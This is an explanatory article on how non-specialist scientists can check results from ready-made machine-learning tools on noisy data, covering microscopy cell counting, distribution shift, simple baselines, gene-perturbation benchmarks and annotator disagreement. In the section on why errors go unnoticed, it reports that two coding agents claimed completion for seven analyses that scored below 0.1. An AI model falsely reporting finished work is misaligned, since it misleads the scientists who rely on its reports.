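# Using ready-made machine learning on noisy experimental data: what goes wrong for non-specialists and how to check the results

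## What ready-made deep-learning tools do, and why noisy data are hard for them

Deep learning is a way of making software from examples. To make a program that finds cells in microscope images, a developer collects images in which people have already marked the cells. An automatic procedure then adjusts a large mathematical function, called a neural network, until its output agrees with the marks. The developer doesn't have to specify what a cell looks like. Biologists now use such programs to count and outline cells, chemists to identify compounds from their spectra, and astronomers to clean and sort images of the sky. Few of them built the program they use. They use ready-made tools, meaning software with a trained or easily trainable model that a scientist can run without writing or understanding the model. The typical user is a domain scientist, a researcher trained in an experimental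 field but not in machine learning.

It is easier to get an answer from such a tool than to check whether the answer is right, especially when the data are noisy. Noise here means variation in a measurement, random or structured, that does not come from the thing under study. Counting cells shows most of what can go wrong. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a drug reduces the number of cells in a dish. The biologist stains the nuclei with a fluorescent dye and keeps the lamp low, because strong light bleaches the dye and harms living cells. The images are dim and grainy, and there are thousands of them, so the biologist wants to avoid counting by hand.

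### From marked images to a count

A network turns an image x into an output f(x, w), where w stands for the weights, adjustable numbers that often run into the millions. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. During training, a loss function L condenses the difference between the output and the marked answer into a single number, and the computer works out for every weight how a tiny change would alter L. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

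w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. After many rounds over many images the error stops falling and training ends. Saalfeld gives this account in *AI in a Nutshell*, a chapter of an online textbook for microscopists, HHMI Janelia's *AI in Microscopy* (2026). From then on the weights stay fixed. Practitioners call the use of the finished model on new images prediction, or inference. It takes seconds to minutes, while training can take weeks.

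The marks define the model's task. Counting nuclei requires the model to separate two that touch, so somebody has to mark each nucleus individually. Developers treat these marks as ground truth, the correct answers against which they score a model, but the marks can contain errors. In Saalfeld's example, which matters for dim images, if annotators skip faint nuclei at the edge of the field, the model will skip them too, "silently and everywhere".

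Developers divide their marked images into three groups. They use training images to set the weights, validation images to choose settings and decide when to stop, and test images, kept aside until the end, to calculate the final score. This division guards against overfitting. A network with millions of weights can fit the peculiarities of its training images, including their grain, and do worse on new ones. When this happens, the error on the training images keeps falling while the error on the validation images starts to rise. Stopping training early and using more varied training images both help. Weigert, in *Collecting Training Data*, a later chapter of the same textbook, adds that all images from one specimen belong in the same group. Splitting them between groups is a form of data leakage and makes the test score too high. Even without leakage, the test score measures performance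 only on images like the developer's own. If all three groups came from one microscope, the score is weak evidence of how well the network will work on images from another.

Marking cells is slow, so most users start from a pretrained model, whose weights someone else has already set. Othman, Ahmed and colleagues note in *Artificial intelligence in experimental and clinical in vitro analysis* (2026) that Cellpose, a widely used cell-finding tool, was trained on more than 70,000 hand-outlined objects. A user can run such a model as it is or fine-tune it, which means marking some of the laboratory's own images and continuing the training on them. According to Saalfeld, a few hundred annotations can then often replace the tens of thousands otherwise needed.

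### How the tools reach a laboratory

Many biologists first use deep learning through a plug-in. ImageJ and its extended version Fiji are free image-analysis programs, and the plug-in deepImageJ runs trained networks inside them. In *Bridging the gap*, its developers describe version 3.0, which, unlike earlier versions, can run networks that depend on recent deep-learning software. People who want to train or fine-tune a model themselves can use online notebooks such as ZeroCostDL4Mic, a set that runs on Google's computers and requires very little programming. It is still maintained, and the newest update on the Henriques Lab's page *Artificial Intelligence for Image Data Analysis in the Life Sciences* dates from 29 March 2026. Electron microscopists can use a similar no-code service, *DeepEM Playground*.

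The models often come from a public collection called the BioImage Model Zoo, or BioImage.IO. CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results, counts 122 models from 13 partners, and nine programs with menus and buttons can load models from the collection. AI4Life, the European project behind much of this work, has ended, but Dörr and Serrano-Solano expect the collection to continue, as they write in *What's next for AI4Life?*. Scientists can also run the models on Galaxy, a web platform for building analysis workflows, as AI4Life announced in *The BioImage Model Zoo meets the Galaxy platform* (2025). The microscope maker Leica offers 26 of them for drag-and-drop use in version 15 of its Aivia software, according to AI4Life (2025).

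AI assistants are the newest way to use ready-made tools. The user types a request in ordinary language, and an agent (a language model that can run software, inspect the outcome and try again) carries out the analysis. In *Agentic-J*, Johanns, Moor and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that opens in a browser beside Fiji, comes with Cellpose and a similar tool, StarDist, and keeps every script it runs. They tried it on a study of parasites inside host cells. Its overall accuracy was 89%, but it recognised only half of the parasites in dying cells. Overall accuracy stayed high because only about two in nine parasites, judging by the percentages, were in dying cells. The assistant documented the shortfall in its report and listed possible causes.

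These systems can count cells. In *BIABench*, Pan, Panzeri and colleagues (2026) had six agents redo sixteen analyses from published studies. On cell counting and two other routine tasks, every agent scored at least 0.56 out of 1, and the best scored 0.85 to 0.96.

With any of these routes, users still need to check how well a model works on their own images. The BioImage Model Zoo runs automatic tests on every model that developers submit, but these tests cannot include images that a user has yet to take. ZeroCostDL4Mic supplies tools for scoring a model against ground truth, but Othman and colleagues point out that users remain responsible for the quality of the training data and for validation on outside data.

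### Four difficulties that pass for noise

Random noise has a simple law. Light arrives as photons, and photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, repeated exposures of the same unchanged cell scatter around N with a standard deviation of about √N, so the relative error is √N/N, or 1/√N. A pixel with 100 counts carries an error of 10%, one with 10,000 counts an error of 1%. Ten times the precision costs a hundred times the light, and the biologist with the living cells cannot afford it. (Real detectors add some noise of their own on top.)

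The same arithmetic shows why dim cells can still be found. Suppose nuclei give 100 counts per pixel and the background gives 80. The difference is 20 and its error is √(100 + 80), or about 13, so one pixel is not enough to tell a nucleus from the background. Summed over 100 neighbouring pixels, the counts are 10,000 and 8,000. The difference is then 2,000 and its error about 134, so the difference is about 15 times the error. Any method for finding dim cells has to pool pixels in some such way. Training suits a network to this by fitting its weights to the sizes and shapes of nuclei, so random noise is probably the difficulty that deep learning handles best.

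Pooling works only if the errors in neighbouring pixels are independent, and with structured noise they are not. The camera may add stripes, the lamp may light the centre of the field more than the edges, or the tissue itself may glow. Pooling more pixels then adds up the same error. An earlier draft of HHMI Janelia's *AI in Microscopy* describes a case involving microglia, the immune cells of the brain, in live zebrafish. The signal faded with depth, and the skin glowed as brightly as the cells. An analyst retrained Cellpose on these images, and the new model found no cells. Nearly every training pixel was background, so labelling every pixel as background already gave a low error. The analyst eventually succeeded with ilastik, a simpler program that sorts pixels into classes, after giving it a separate class for skin.

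Some variation in the data comes from differences between the samples themselves rather than from measurement error. Cells differ in size, shape, brightness and crowding, and a model may have been trained on only part of that range. Uhlmann, Donati and Sage (2022), in *A Practical Guide to Supervised Deep Learning for Bioimage Analysis*, give the example of a network that is trained on round cells and then has to outline cells with much more complicated shapes. In the drug experiment, if the drug makes nuclei smaller or fainter and the training images showed only untreated cells, the model will miss more nuclei in the treated dishes, and the drug will appear to kill cells. Missing a tenth of the nuclei in every dish would distort the comparison far less.

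Instruments and operators vary as well. Weigert describes a segmentation model that scaled brightness using values from its training images. Later images came from a detector with a different gain and were ten times brighter, and the model outlined objects in them poorly. The new images looked familiar on screen because the viewing software adjusted the contrast automatically. Pixel size matters too. Uhlmann and colleagues tested a model trained on images 512 pixels wide by giving it one picture at sizes from 128 to 1,024 pixels, and found that detection quality depended strongly on size. Problems can also come from small changes within one laboratory, such as a lamp drifting in brightness during a single experiment or two technicians staining, focusing or annotating differently.

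Distribution shift (also called domain shift or data set shift) is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. Uhlmann and colleagues warn that even a small shift can degrade performance unpredictably, with results ranging from slightly worse to irrelevant. Distribution shift needs a different remedy from random noise. A longer exposure reduces the effect of random noise by collecting more photons, but it will not make treated cells resemble untreated ones, and it can cause a shift by making the images brighter than those in the training data.

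### Why nothing looks wrong

A trained network does arithmetic on its input using fixed numbers. Given an array of pixel values in the right format, it returns an output of the usual form, whether the picture shows nuclei, a galaxy or an empty slide. It has no step that would stop the calculation and report unfamiliar input unless a developer has added a separate test for it.

Older methods fail too, but their failures are often easier to see. A threshold, which counts every pixel above a certain brightness as nucleus, will leave ragged or empty masks when the stain is faint, and the user knows why. Training has fitted a network to produce outlines that look like nuclei, so its mistakes tend to look like nuclei as well. Uhlmann and colleagues show an extreme case. A restoration model had trained on microtubules, the thin tubes of the cell's skeleton, and its input was an image of nuclear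 pores, which look like small blobs. It drew tubes. (Specialists call such invented structure a hallucination.)

Saalfeld describes errors of this sort as "systematic rather than sporadic, confident rather than hesitant". When a tired person counts nuclei, the errors go in both directions and partly cancel over a thousand images. But a model that misses faint nuclei does so in every image, so the total is too low, with no extra scatter to indicate a problem.

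Users usually check the results by opening a few images and looking at the coloured outlines. This catches gross failures, but it can also lead them to trust the remaining images too much, because a model that looks convincing on a handful of images can fail unnoticed on the rest, as Schwartz and Adjavon warn in *Output Quality*. An AI assistant can add to this misplaced trust by saying that it has completed the task. In the runs where Pan and colleagues had all six agents use the same language model, two general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, produced seven results that scored below 0.1 and claimed completion for all seven. Two microscopy agents, CopilotJ and Agentic-J, produced eleven results that scored below 0.1 but claimed completion for none, so designers can avoid this kind of false assurance.

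### The warning of 2021

The usual statement of this concern in bioimage analysis is *Avoiding a replication crisis in deep-learning-based bioimage analysis* (2021), by Laine, Arganda-Carreras and colleagues. They argue from the fact that a model generally performs well only on images similar to its training images. Public collections and web tools let anyone apply a model to new data, but the user can seldom confirm that the training set represented those data well. The developer's published score does not help much, because developers often evaluate on images close to the ones they trained on. The model's performance on the user's images is therefore unknown until the user measures it. Laine and colleagues conclude that this measurement is the end user's responsibility as well as the developer's. The user can mark a few images by hand, or take a few bright, low-noise exposures, and compare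 the model's output with them. Later sections call the user's own data with trusted answers a reference set.

The title is more alarming than the evidence in the paper. Laine and colleagues drew on their own experience and on conversations with developers and users, and they did not estimate how many published results were wrong. They were also not the first to worry, since they cite cautionary reviews from 2019 onward. But their argument depends only on the premise that performance on unfamiliar images is unknown, not on a failure rate, and the microtubule model and the tenfold change in detector gain both support that premise.

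A more practical objection is that the check is hardest to make on the data that need it. Laine and colleagues hold that users can almost always obtain ground truth. But Weigert notes that a long exposure of living cells may bleach the dye or blur a moving cell. Two experts who mark the same faint nuclei may also disagree.

Models have become much broader since 2021. *CellSAM*'s developers report that the model, which dates from late 2025 and is open to anyone through a website, outlines mammalian cells, yeast and bacteria at human level across several kinds of microscopy. A biologist with ordinary images is therefore less likely to meet a gross failure than five years ago, but it has become harder to find out whether the images are ordinary. In 2022 Uhlmann and colleagues advised readers to avoid any pretrained model whose training set was not available. But Saalfeld writes that the original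 training data are usually out of reach for the large general-purpose models that many tools now build on, so testing is the only way to learn where such a model stops working.

Ready-made tools also still require work from the user. *AI4Life Open Calls and Public Challenges* (Galinova, Seifi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 22 microscopy projects that AI4Life supported out of 151 applications. The organisers had looked for projects that were ready for AI, but most still took substantial effort. Galinova and colleagues now think the bottleneck is data, annotations and shared infrastructure, and no longer the models.

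## Deciding whether to use a learned model and which one

A learned model takes work to choose, adapt and check, so the first question is whether the analysis needs one. That depends on what the scientist intends to claim. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, write that a rough idea of a model's performance is often enough to decide whether to deploy it in engineering, whereas a scientific claim can depend on small differences. They say researchers must argue explicitly for how a model's score supports their claim. That argument is easier to make before the analysis, when there is no result to defend.

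### From the claim to a tolerable error

Suppose the biologist with the drug and the dishes wants to claim that the drug reduces the number of cells by at least 20%. The tool finds a share r(c) of the nuclei in untreated dishes and a share r(t) in treated ones. If it reports no false nuclei, then

measured ratio = true ratio × r(t) / r(c)

If the drug does nothing, but the tool finds 95% of untreated nuclei and only 85% of treated ones, the measured ratio is 0.89 and the drug appears to kill about a tenth of the cells. A worse tool that finds 85% in both groups would give the right ratio. A biologist who can accept a spurious effect of 5% therefore needs r(t)/r(c) to stay between 0.95 and 1.05, and the individual shares matter less. To estimate how many cells a dish contains, the biologist would need r(c) to be close to 1. The biologist, not the software, has to choose the 5% limit by judging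 how large an effect would matter scientifically.

### Trying the simple method first

A baseline is a simple method that a learned model must beat to justify its use. For stained nuclei, Uhlmann and colleagues suggest trying an automatic brightness threshold, a watershed (a classical algorithm that splits touching objects) or a random-forest pixel classifier before marking any images for fine-tuning. Free programs such as Fiji, ilastik and CellProfiler offer such methods. If one of them keeps the ratio within the tolerance, the biologist can stop. If none does, the biologist will have learned what makes the images difficult, which helps in choosing a network and deciding what to mark.

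A comparison with a baseline can also mislead, as Kapoor and Narayanan found in political science, where researchers predict the outbreak of civil war from features such as GDP and poverty. The older method is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Newer studies use random forests and similar models, which combine many decision trees, and several reported near-perfect performance. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the 12 papers that came with complete code and data. They found errors in all four papers that claimed complex models were superior, and in none of the others.

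The study's preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gives the scores before and after correction. For the papers by Muchlinski and colleagues, Colaresi and Mahmood, and Wang, the scores are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Paper | Best tree-based model, reported | Best logistic regression, reported | Best tree-based model, corrected | Best logistic regression, corrected |
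|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

In the fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues, some features were stand-ins for the outcome. After this was corrected, no model did better than assuming that each country's situation would be the same as the year before.

The errors in the other three came from missing data. More than 95% of the values in Muchlinski and colleagues' test set were missing, and they filled the gaps with software that had access to the training data, the test data and the answers. The filled-in values therefore carried information about the answers. This is a form of data leakage, a problem Kapoor and Narayanan found documented in 17 fields. The filled-in values clustered in different narrow ranges for war and for peace. A random forest can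 pick out a narrow range, but logistic regression gives each feature one coefficient, so its prediction can only rise or fall with the feature. In the papers by Colaresi and Mahmood and by Wang, which reused the filled-in data, correcting the error lowered the best tree-based score by 0.12 to 0.16 and left logistic regression almost unchanged. In Muchlinski and colleagues' paper both scores fell sharply, so running a baseline on contaminated data does not necessarily reveal the contamination.

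Small test sets can also make a comparison between models too uncertain to be useful. One of the 12 papers tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of war. The reported AUC was 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than its baselines. Nine of the 12 papers gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty for such comparisons.

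### Seven deep models and a sum

Civil wars are rare and their records are patchy, which probably favours simple models. The same question arose in 2025 in molecular biology, which has far more data. Switching a gene on or off changes the activity of many others, and biologists would like to predict those changes without running every experiment. Several groups had trained foundation models (large general-purpose networks) on gene activity in millions of single cells, and some claimed that their models could make such predictions. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple baselines.

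They first tested pairs of genes. In the data, experimenters had boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs in a line of cancer cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues fine-tuned the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, had them predict the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits. For genes A and B the main baseline was

prediction = y(A) + y(B) − y(0)

where y(A) and y(B) are the activity levels measured after boosting each gene alone, on a logarithmic scale, and y(0) are those of unaltered cells. The formula uses no data from pairs. Every deep model had a substantially larger error, measured over the 1,000 most active genes. A sum cannot predict interactions, meaning pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues scored those separately. None of the models found them better than a baseline that predicts no change at all.

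The second test concerned genes that nobody had altered in the training data. One baseline was the average over all training experiments. The other was a linear model,

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

in which G describes each measured gene by ten numbers, P describes each altered gene by ten numbers, b holds the averages, and fitting determines the 10 × 10 matrix W. No deep model consistently beat either baseline. One version of the linear model did consistently beat everything else. Its P came from a separate dataset of gene-alteration experiments. Pretraining on experiments of the right kind helped more than pretraining on an enormous collection of undisturbed cells.

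The developers of these models had published their own comparisons, but some of the baselines were weak. The linear model in the evaluation of scGPT, one of the foundation models, appears to have predicted no change for every unseen gene. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers to review the new test code, which makes it less likely that the models were misused. They acknowledge using only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, but other groups found similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) beat the leading deep models with a simple baseline. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues found that simple averages performed comparably to established methods on ten datasets.

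### The dispute over scores

Miller and colleagues replied, in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, that the scores were mainly at fault. They tested 13 scores on 14 datasets, using predictions that should do well and predictions that should do badly, and found that common scores often separated the two poorly. On scores that did separate them, deep models beat the average and the linear model, and in some cases even the sum.

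Most alterations to a cell leave the activity of most genes unchanged, so a model that predicts no change can score very well. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) found correlations above 0.95 between predicted and measured activity on most datasets, with little difference between methods. Scoring only the genes that changed most also has a weakness. *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, 2025) notes that such a score has no negative examples, so it misses false alarms, where a model predicts a change in a gene that did not change.

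*Where Simple Baselines Fail*, a 2026 conference paper, reconciles much of this conflicting evidence. Across nine datasets, simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations but did poorly on about 30%. On those harder evaluations, scGPT and two other deep-learning models were better than the baselines at identifying which genes respond and in which direction, but not at predicting how much they respond. This advantage is hard to see in an average over all cases.

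The clearest win for deep learning in this debate comes from Li and colleagues, who compared 13 methods on 25 datasets. Lists of the most changed genes from PerturbNet, a deep generative model, overlapped with the measured lists by 0.56 on average, while most other methods could not recover the changed genes reliably on several datasets. PerturbNet predicts a whole population of cells, which gives the average and the spread between cells that are both needed to test statistically for changed genes. This is a good reason for a biologist who wants a shortlist of genes to study next to choose PerturbNet. However, when the separate effects of altering two genes are known, Li and colleagues found that sums of those effects and linear models were still highly competitive for predicting overall activity after altering both.

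The newest comparisons have not found one method that is best in general. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods, not including PerturbNet, and a random forest supplied with a public catalogue of gene functions did best overall. With one of the paper's scores, the top-ranked method changed in 86.7% of cases when more genes were counted. So the scientist has to choose the score along with the claim, before seeing which model it favours. The choice of baseline also depends on the task. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, a 2026 review, recommends the sum for combinations, the average or no change where effects are small, and a regularised linear model for testing whether a network's extra complexity helps.

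The case for deep learning is stronger in microscopy. Laine and colleagues judged in 2021 that it outperformed most other algorithms on a broad range of image-analysis tasks, although they gave no side-by-side scores. But it is not always the better choice, since ilastik succeeded on the zebrafish images in which a retrained Cellpose found nothing.

### Pretrained, fine-tuned or new

A scientist whose baseline falls short can run a pretrained model as it is, fine-tune one, or train a new one.

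Running a pretrained model unchanged requires no training data, only a reference set for checking the output. The main skill is preparing the input, for instance by matching the pixel size and brightness scale that the model requires. These models typically fail because of distribution shift, meaning that the new data differ from the training data. For this reason, Uhlmann and colleagues advised in 2022 adapting pretrained models in the great majority of cases. They made an exception for Cellpose and NucleAIzer, whose developers regularly retrained them on users' images, but only for the kinds of image in the training data.

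Fine-tuning requires a small, carefully marked training set from the user's own experiment, separate from the reference set. The user can retrain the whole network, or freeze some layers and retrain the rest. The marked images should cover the variation in the experiment, including different days, instruments and treatments, so that the model does not adapt to one batch. The user also needs to mark images consistently and watch for overfitting. Fine-tuning can also produce a model that makes generic predictions, as happened when the Cellpose model was retrained on zebrafish images. Li and colleagues found that scGPT's predictions moved towards the population average as fine-tuning went on.

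Training a network from scratch is the most demanding option. It often takes tens of thousands of annotations, as well as computing power and someone who can choose the network's design and settings. With too few examples, the network will overfit. Training from scratch makes sense when no existing model suits the data, for example with a new kind of instrument. Small models are much less demanding. Panagopoulos and colleagues trained their random forest on datasets of 86 to 2,393 altered genes. They used the catalogue of gene functions for knowledge that a network would have had to learn from data.

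It usually makes sense to start with a pretrained model, fine-tune it if its errors on the reference set exceed the tolerance, and train a new network only if fine-tuning also fails. When several pretrained models are available, the gene experiments suggest choosing one trained on data similar to the task's over one that is only larger. Uhlmann and colleagues warn that small differences between candidates may be due to chance, so the top score alone is a poor reason to pick a model that is harder to use or less well documented.

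### What to read before installing anything

A tool's documentation and the paper behind it should answer these questions:

- What did the developers train the model on? Useful descriptions name the instruments, sample types, stains and magnifications, and say who marked the data.
- Which version is this? Popular models keep changing after publication, so the published score may belong to an older one. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues ran version 0.1.2 of a model called GEARS, while scFoundation, another model in their test, contains a modified copy of version 0.0.2.
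- What input does the model require? scFoundation needs the same genes as in its pretraining data. Most of them were missing from all three datasets in the test on unseen genes, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had to leave it out of that test.
- What checks come with it? Laine and colleagues recommend tools with built-in evaluation, and with source code and example data, so that a user can first reproduce the developers' result. A tool for training should also help to detect overfitting.
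- Which baseline did the developers beat? If it was one that always predicts no change, the comparison says little.

An active user forum is a good sign as well, because other users may already have reported the failure that matters.

### When the training data are secret

Without the training data, a user cannot judge how unfamiliar the new data are. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) reports that all the predictors in its comparison, simple and deep, lost most of their accuracy on gene alterations whose effects were far from anything in training. Someone who has the training data can measure that distance and anticipate the errors.

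A model with disclosed training data is therefore the better choice if it performs about as well on the reference set. If only the undisclosed model is good enough, the user should give little weight to its scores on public benchmarks, since the developers may have trained on those images. The user's own unpublished data are a safer test, provided they include every condition the study will compare, both treated and untreated cells. Keeping a copy of the exact model also helps. This is impossible with a web service, but the user can rerun a few reference images at the end of the study to see whether the service has changed. If there are no trusted answers for one of the conditions, the user can apply the threshold instead, since its failures are easier to see, or leave that condition out of the claim.

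## Building a reference set when experts disagree about the data

The biologist needs a reference set with trusted counts to calculate r(t) and r(c), the shares of nuclei that the tool finds in treated and untreated dishes. One careful person can mark bright, well-separated nuclei in an afternoon, but two careful people will mark different nuclei in dim images. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each human label as a noisy measurement of a true label. One can therefore estimate a label's error, and sometimes a better measuring instrument is available.

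### Where trusted answers come from

Biologists can often get a clearer reference image from the same microscope by using more light. They photograph a field at the dim setting used in the experiment, photograph it again with a long exposure, and mark the nuclei in the second image, where many nuclei hidden by noise in the first are visible. Because living cells may move or bleach between exposures, Gómez-de-Mariscal, Del Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence to reduce phototoxicity in live imaging*, suggest using preserved samples, which keep still, but warn that such pairs may miss some of the complexity of a live experiment. More light also brightens debris, so the second image may not show which objects are nuclei. A second stain, or an electron microscope image of the same specimen, sometimes can.

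The user knows every answer exactly in simulated images. They can be made with a program that draws nuclei of chosen sizes and brightness and adds blur and noise, or by adding noise to a clean real image. They are useful for finding out how dim a nucleus can get before the tool misses it, and a tool that fails on them has a real problem. But a simulation contains only the difficulties its author thought of, so a tool that passes may still fail on debris or misshapen treated cells.

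Physical standards are objects with known properties, such as fluorescent beads of a certified size. For counting, the biologist could seed two dishes with 10,000 and 8,000 cells and photograph them once the cells have settled. The tool's count for the second dish should be 0.8 times its count for the first, within pipetting error, and nobody has to mark a nucleus. This tests the staining and the microscope along with the software. It cannot show how the tool performs when the drug makes nuclei fainter, because neither dish received the drug.

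Most users will need two or three people to mark the same images without knowing the treatment or seeing each other's marks or the tool's output. They need written rules, with example pictures, for marking nuclei that touch or are out of focus. The biologist should save each person's marks separately before anyone discusses or merges them, because the differences between them are the only direct evidence of how uncertain the marks are.

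### How far experts disagree

Experts can disagree much more than people expect. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues, 2026), three senior retina specialists outlined four kinds of lesion in 51 photographs of the eye. The overlap between two specialists' outlines averaged 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 38% of the lesions were marked by only one specialist. One specialist marked four times as many haemorrhages per image as the others, partly because this specialist used contrast enhancement more often. Many outlines were exactly ten pixels wide, the default size of the software's brush. Some "lesions" were dust on the camera lens, which appeared at the same coordinates in different patients' photographs.

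The specialists had no instructions on how finely to draw. A laboratory can remove some causes of disagreement by fixing the brush size and the contrast. Other disagreements were about what the images showed. Two of the specialists reviewed disputed red spots together and still could not agree which were haemorrhages. Yet when all three graded the severity of the disease by eye, they agreed well, with a chance-corrected score of 0.92, against 0.74 for grades calculated from their outlines. So it helps to measure disagreement in the quantity the study will report, as well as in pixels.

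*A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen, 2026) tested whether a majority vote can fix this. In the study, 104 volunteers outlined objects in photographs taken through water of three degrees of cloudiness, and the researchers checked the outlines against clear pictures of the same scenes. In clear water, the pooled outlines recovered every object. In the cloudiest water, they recovered many, but not those that nearly everyone had missed.

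The volunteers' confidence was also a poor guide to the quality of their outlines. The correlation was weak in clear and moderately cloudy water (0.26) and absent in the cloudiest (−0.01), so telling annotators to mark only what they are sure of is unlikely to help. Seeing clearer pictures first did seem to help, since the best annotator of every very cloudy image had done so. A biologist can copy this by showing annotators a few long exposures, from both treated and untreated dishes, before they start.

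Published agreement figures can overstate how closely annotators agree. *Full segmentation annotations of 3D time-lapse microscopy images of MDA231 cells* (2025) reports an agreement of 0.816 among three annotators, compared with 0.742 for an earlier set of labels. These figures compare each annotator with a combined result that includes that annotator's own marks, so two annotators compared directly would probably agree less.

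### What pooled annotations did in the eLife study

The most thorough test of pooled annotations in fluorescence microscopy is *On the objectivity, reliability, and validity of deep learning enabled bioimage analyses* (Segebarth, Griebel and colleagues, eLife, 2020). The study used images of cFOS, a protein that builds up in the nuclei of recently active nerve cells and gives a weak, noisy signal. Five neuroscientists independently outlined the nuclei in 36 training images and 9 test images, with about 35 nuclei per image. Their agreement beyond chance was only "fair" on a conventional scale, and they disagreed more where the signal was weaker.

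Segebarth and colleagues pooled the experts' outlines with an algorithm called STAPLE. It starts with a guess at the true outlines, estimates how often each expert is right about nuclei and about background, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results stop changing. They then trained 20 models on individual experts' outlines and 36 on the pooled outlines. They also made 9 ensembles, each averaging the output of four models trained on the pooled outlines.

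The images came from mice that had stayed in their home cages or had returned to a chamber where some of them had earlier received electric shocks. In the brain region CA1, every model found more active nuclei in the mice that had returned to the chamber. Whether those nuclei were also brighter depended on who had marked the training images. All the pooled models and ensembles found a significant increase in brightness, but none of the four models trained on expert 1's markings did. Across 30 such comparisons, the majority result was the same for all three strategies. No single-expert model matched it every time, and the ensembles varied least.

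This is good evidence that pooling makes results more repeatable. It is weaker evidence that the results are correct, because Segebarth and colleagues scored the models against a consensus of the same five experts. If all five missed a nucleus, it would count as background in both training and testing. In a review that eLife published with the paper, one reviewer worried that Segebarth and colleagues had made the ensembles look better than they were by discarding bad models. That does not explain the main result, since every pooled model in the main dataset met the criterion for keeping it.

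The same reviewer pointed out that marking images several times is expensive, and suggested giving each expert different images. That might work for training data, but it would hide the experts' disagreement in a reference set.

Tests on four datasets from other laboratories, with only five training images each, left some uncertainty. In one dataset, an expert's manual count rose 3.9-fold after the treatment, while two kinds of ensemble gave 2.3-fold and 1.9-fold increases. All three increases were statistically significant, so they support the claim that the count rose, but not a particular estimate of how much. *Deep learning-enabled segmentation of ambiguous bioimages with deepflash2* (Griebel, Segebarth and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool the group has since released for this way of working.

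### When wrong labels lower the score, and when they raise it

Suppose the tool has to decide whether each of 1,000 blobs is a nucleus or debris. It is right with probability a, the labels are wrong with probability e, and the two kinds of error are independent. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The first term covers blobs where the model and the reference label are both right, and the second covers blobs where both are wrong. The second group counts as correct because, with only two classes, two wrong answers agree. With a = 0.95 and e = 0.10, a model that is right 95% of the time has a measured accuracy of 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86, and even a perfect model would score only 90%. If you know e, you can recover the true accuracy as (measured accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e).

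Medical testing has the same problem. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated* reports on 623 patient samples tested for the gut bacterium campylobacter. The usual reference test, bacterial culture, misses some infections, and treating its results as the truth made every newer test look worse than it was. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives formulas for correcting such distortions.

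Independence is a generous assumption for dim images, because a faint nucleus is hard for everybody. If b is the share of blobs that both the model and the labels get wrong, the general formula is

measured accuracy = a − e + 2b

The score is therefore too high whenever the model repeats more than half of the label errors. Say the annotators mistook 100 faint nuclei for debris in a set of 1,000 objects. A model trained on similar labels repeats 90 of those errors and makes 10 of its own. It is right 90% of the time, but its score is 0.90 − 0.10 + 0.18, or 98%.

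A moderate correlation between what a test detects and what the reference detects can make the test look more sensitive than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* describes a test that detects 80% of infections and a reference that detects 50%. Measured against that reference, the test appears to detect 80%, the correct figure, if the two sets of detections are independent among infected people, but 96% if their correlation is 0.4. The same arithmetic would apply to a tool that finds 80% of nuclei and is checked against annotators who find only the brighter half.

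Testing a tool against a reference set made by correcting its own outlines would largely compare the tool with itself, though this method saves time in making training data. In a second round, Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues had three people, one of them from the first round, correct lesion maps drawn by a model. Agreement rose to 0.71, and about 90% of the final lesions came from the model. The annotators adjusted four of the 448 model outlines they kept. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues did not test whether the annotators trusted the model too much.

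Labeling errors that vary with the treatment can distort the measured effect more than random errors do. In a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), random label errors shrank a true effect of 1.0 to about 0.62. Two other simulated annotators, whose errors were systematic, were more accurate overall but inflated the effect by a larger amount. The people marking the dishes should therefore not know which ones received the drug.

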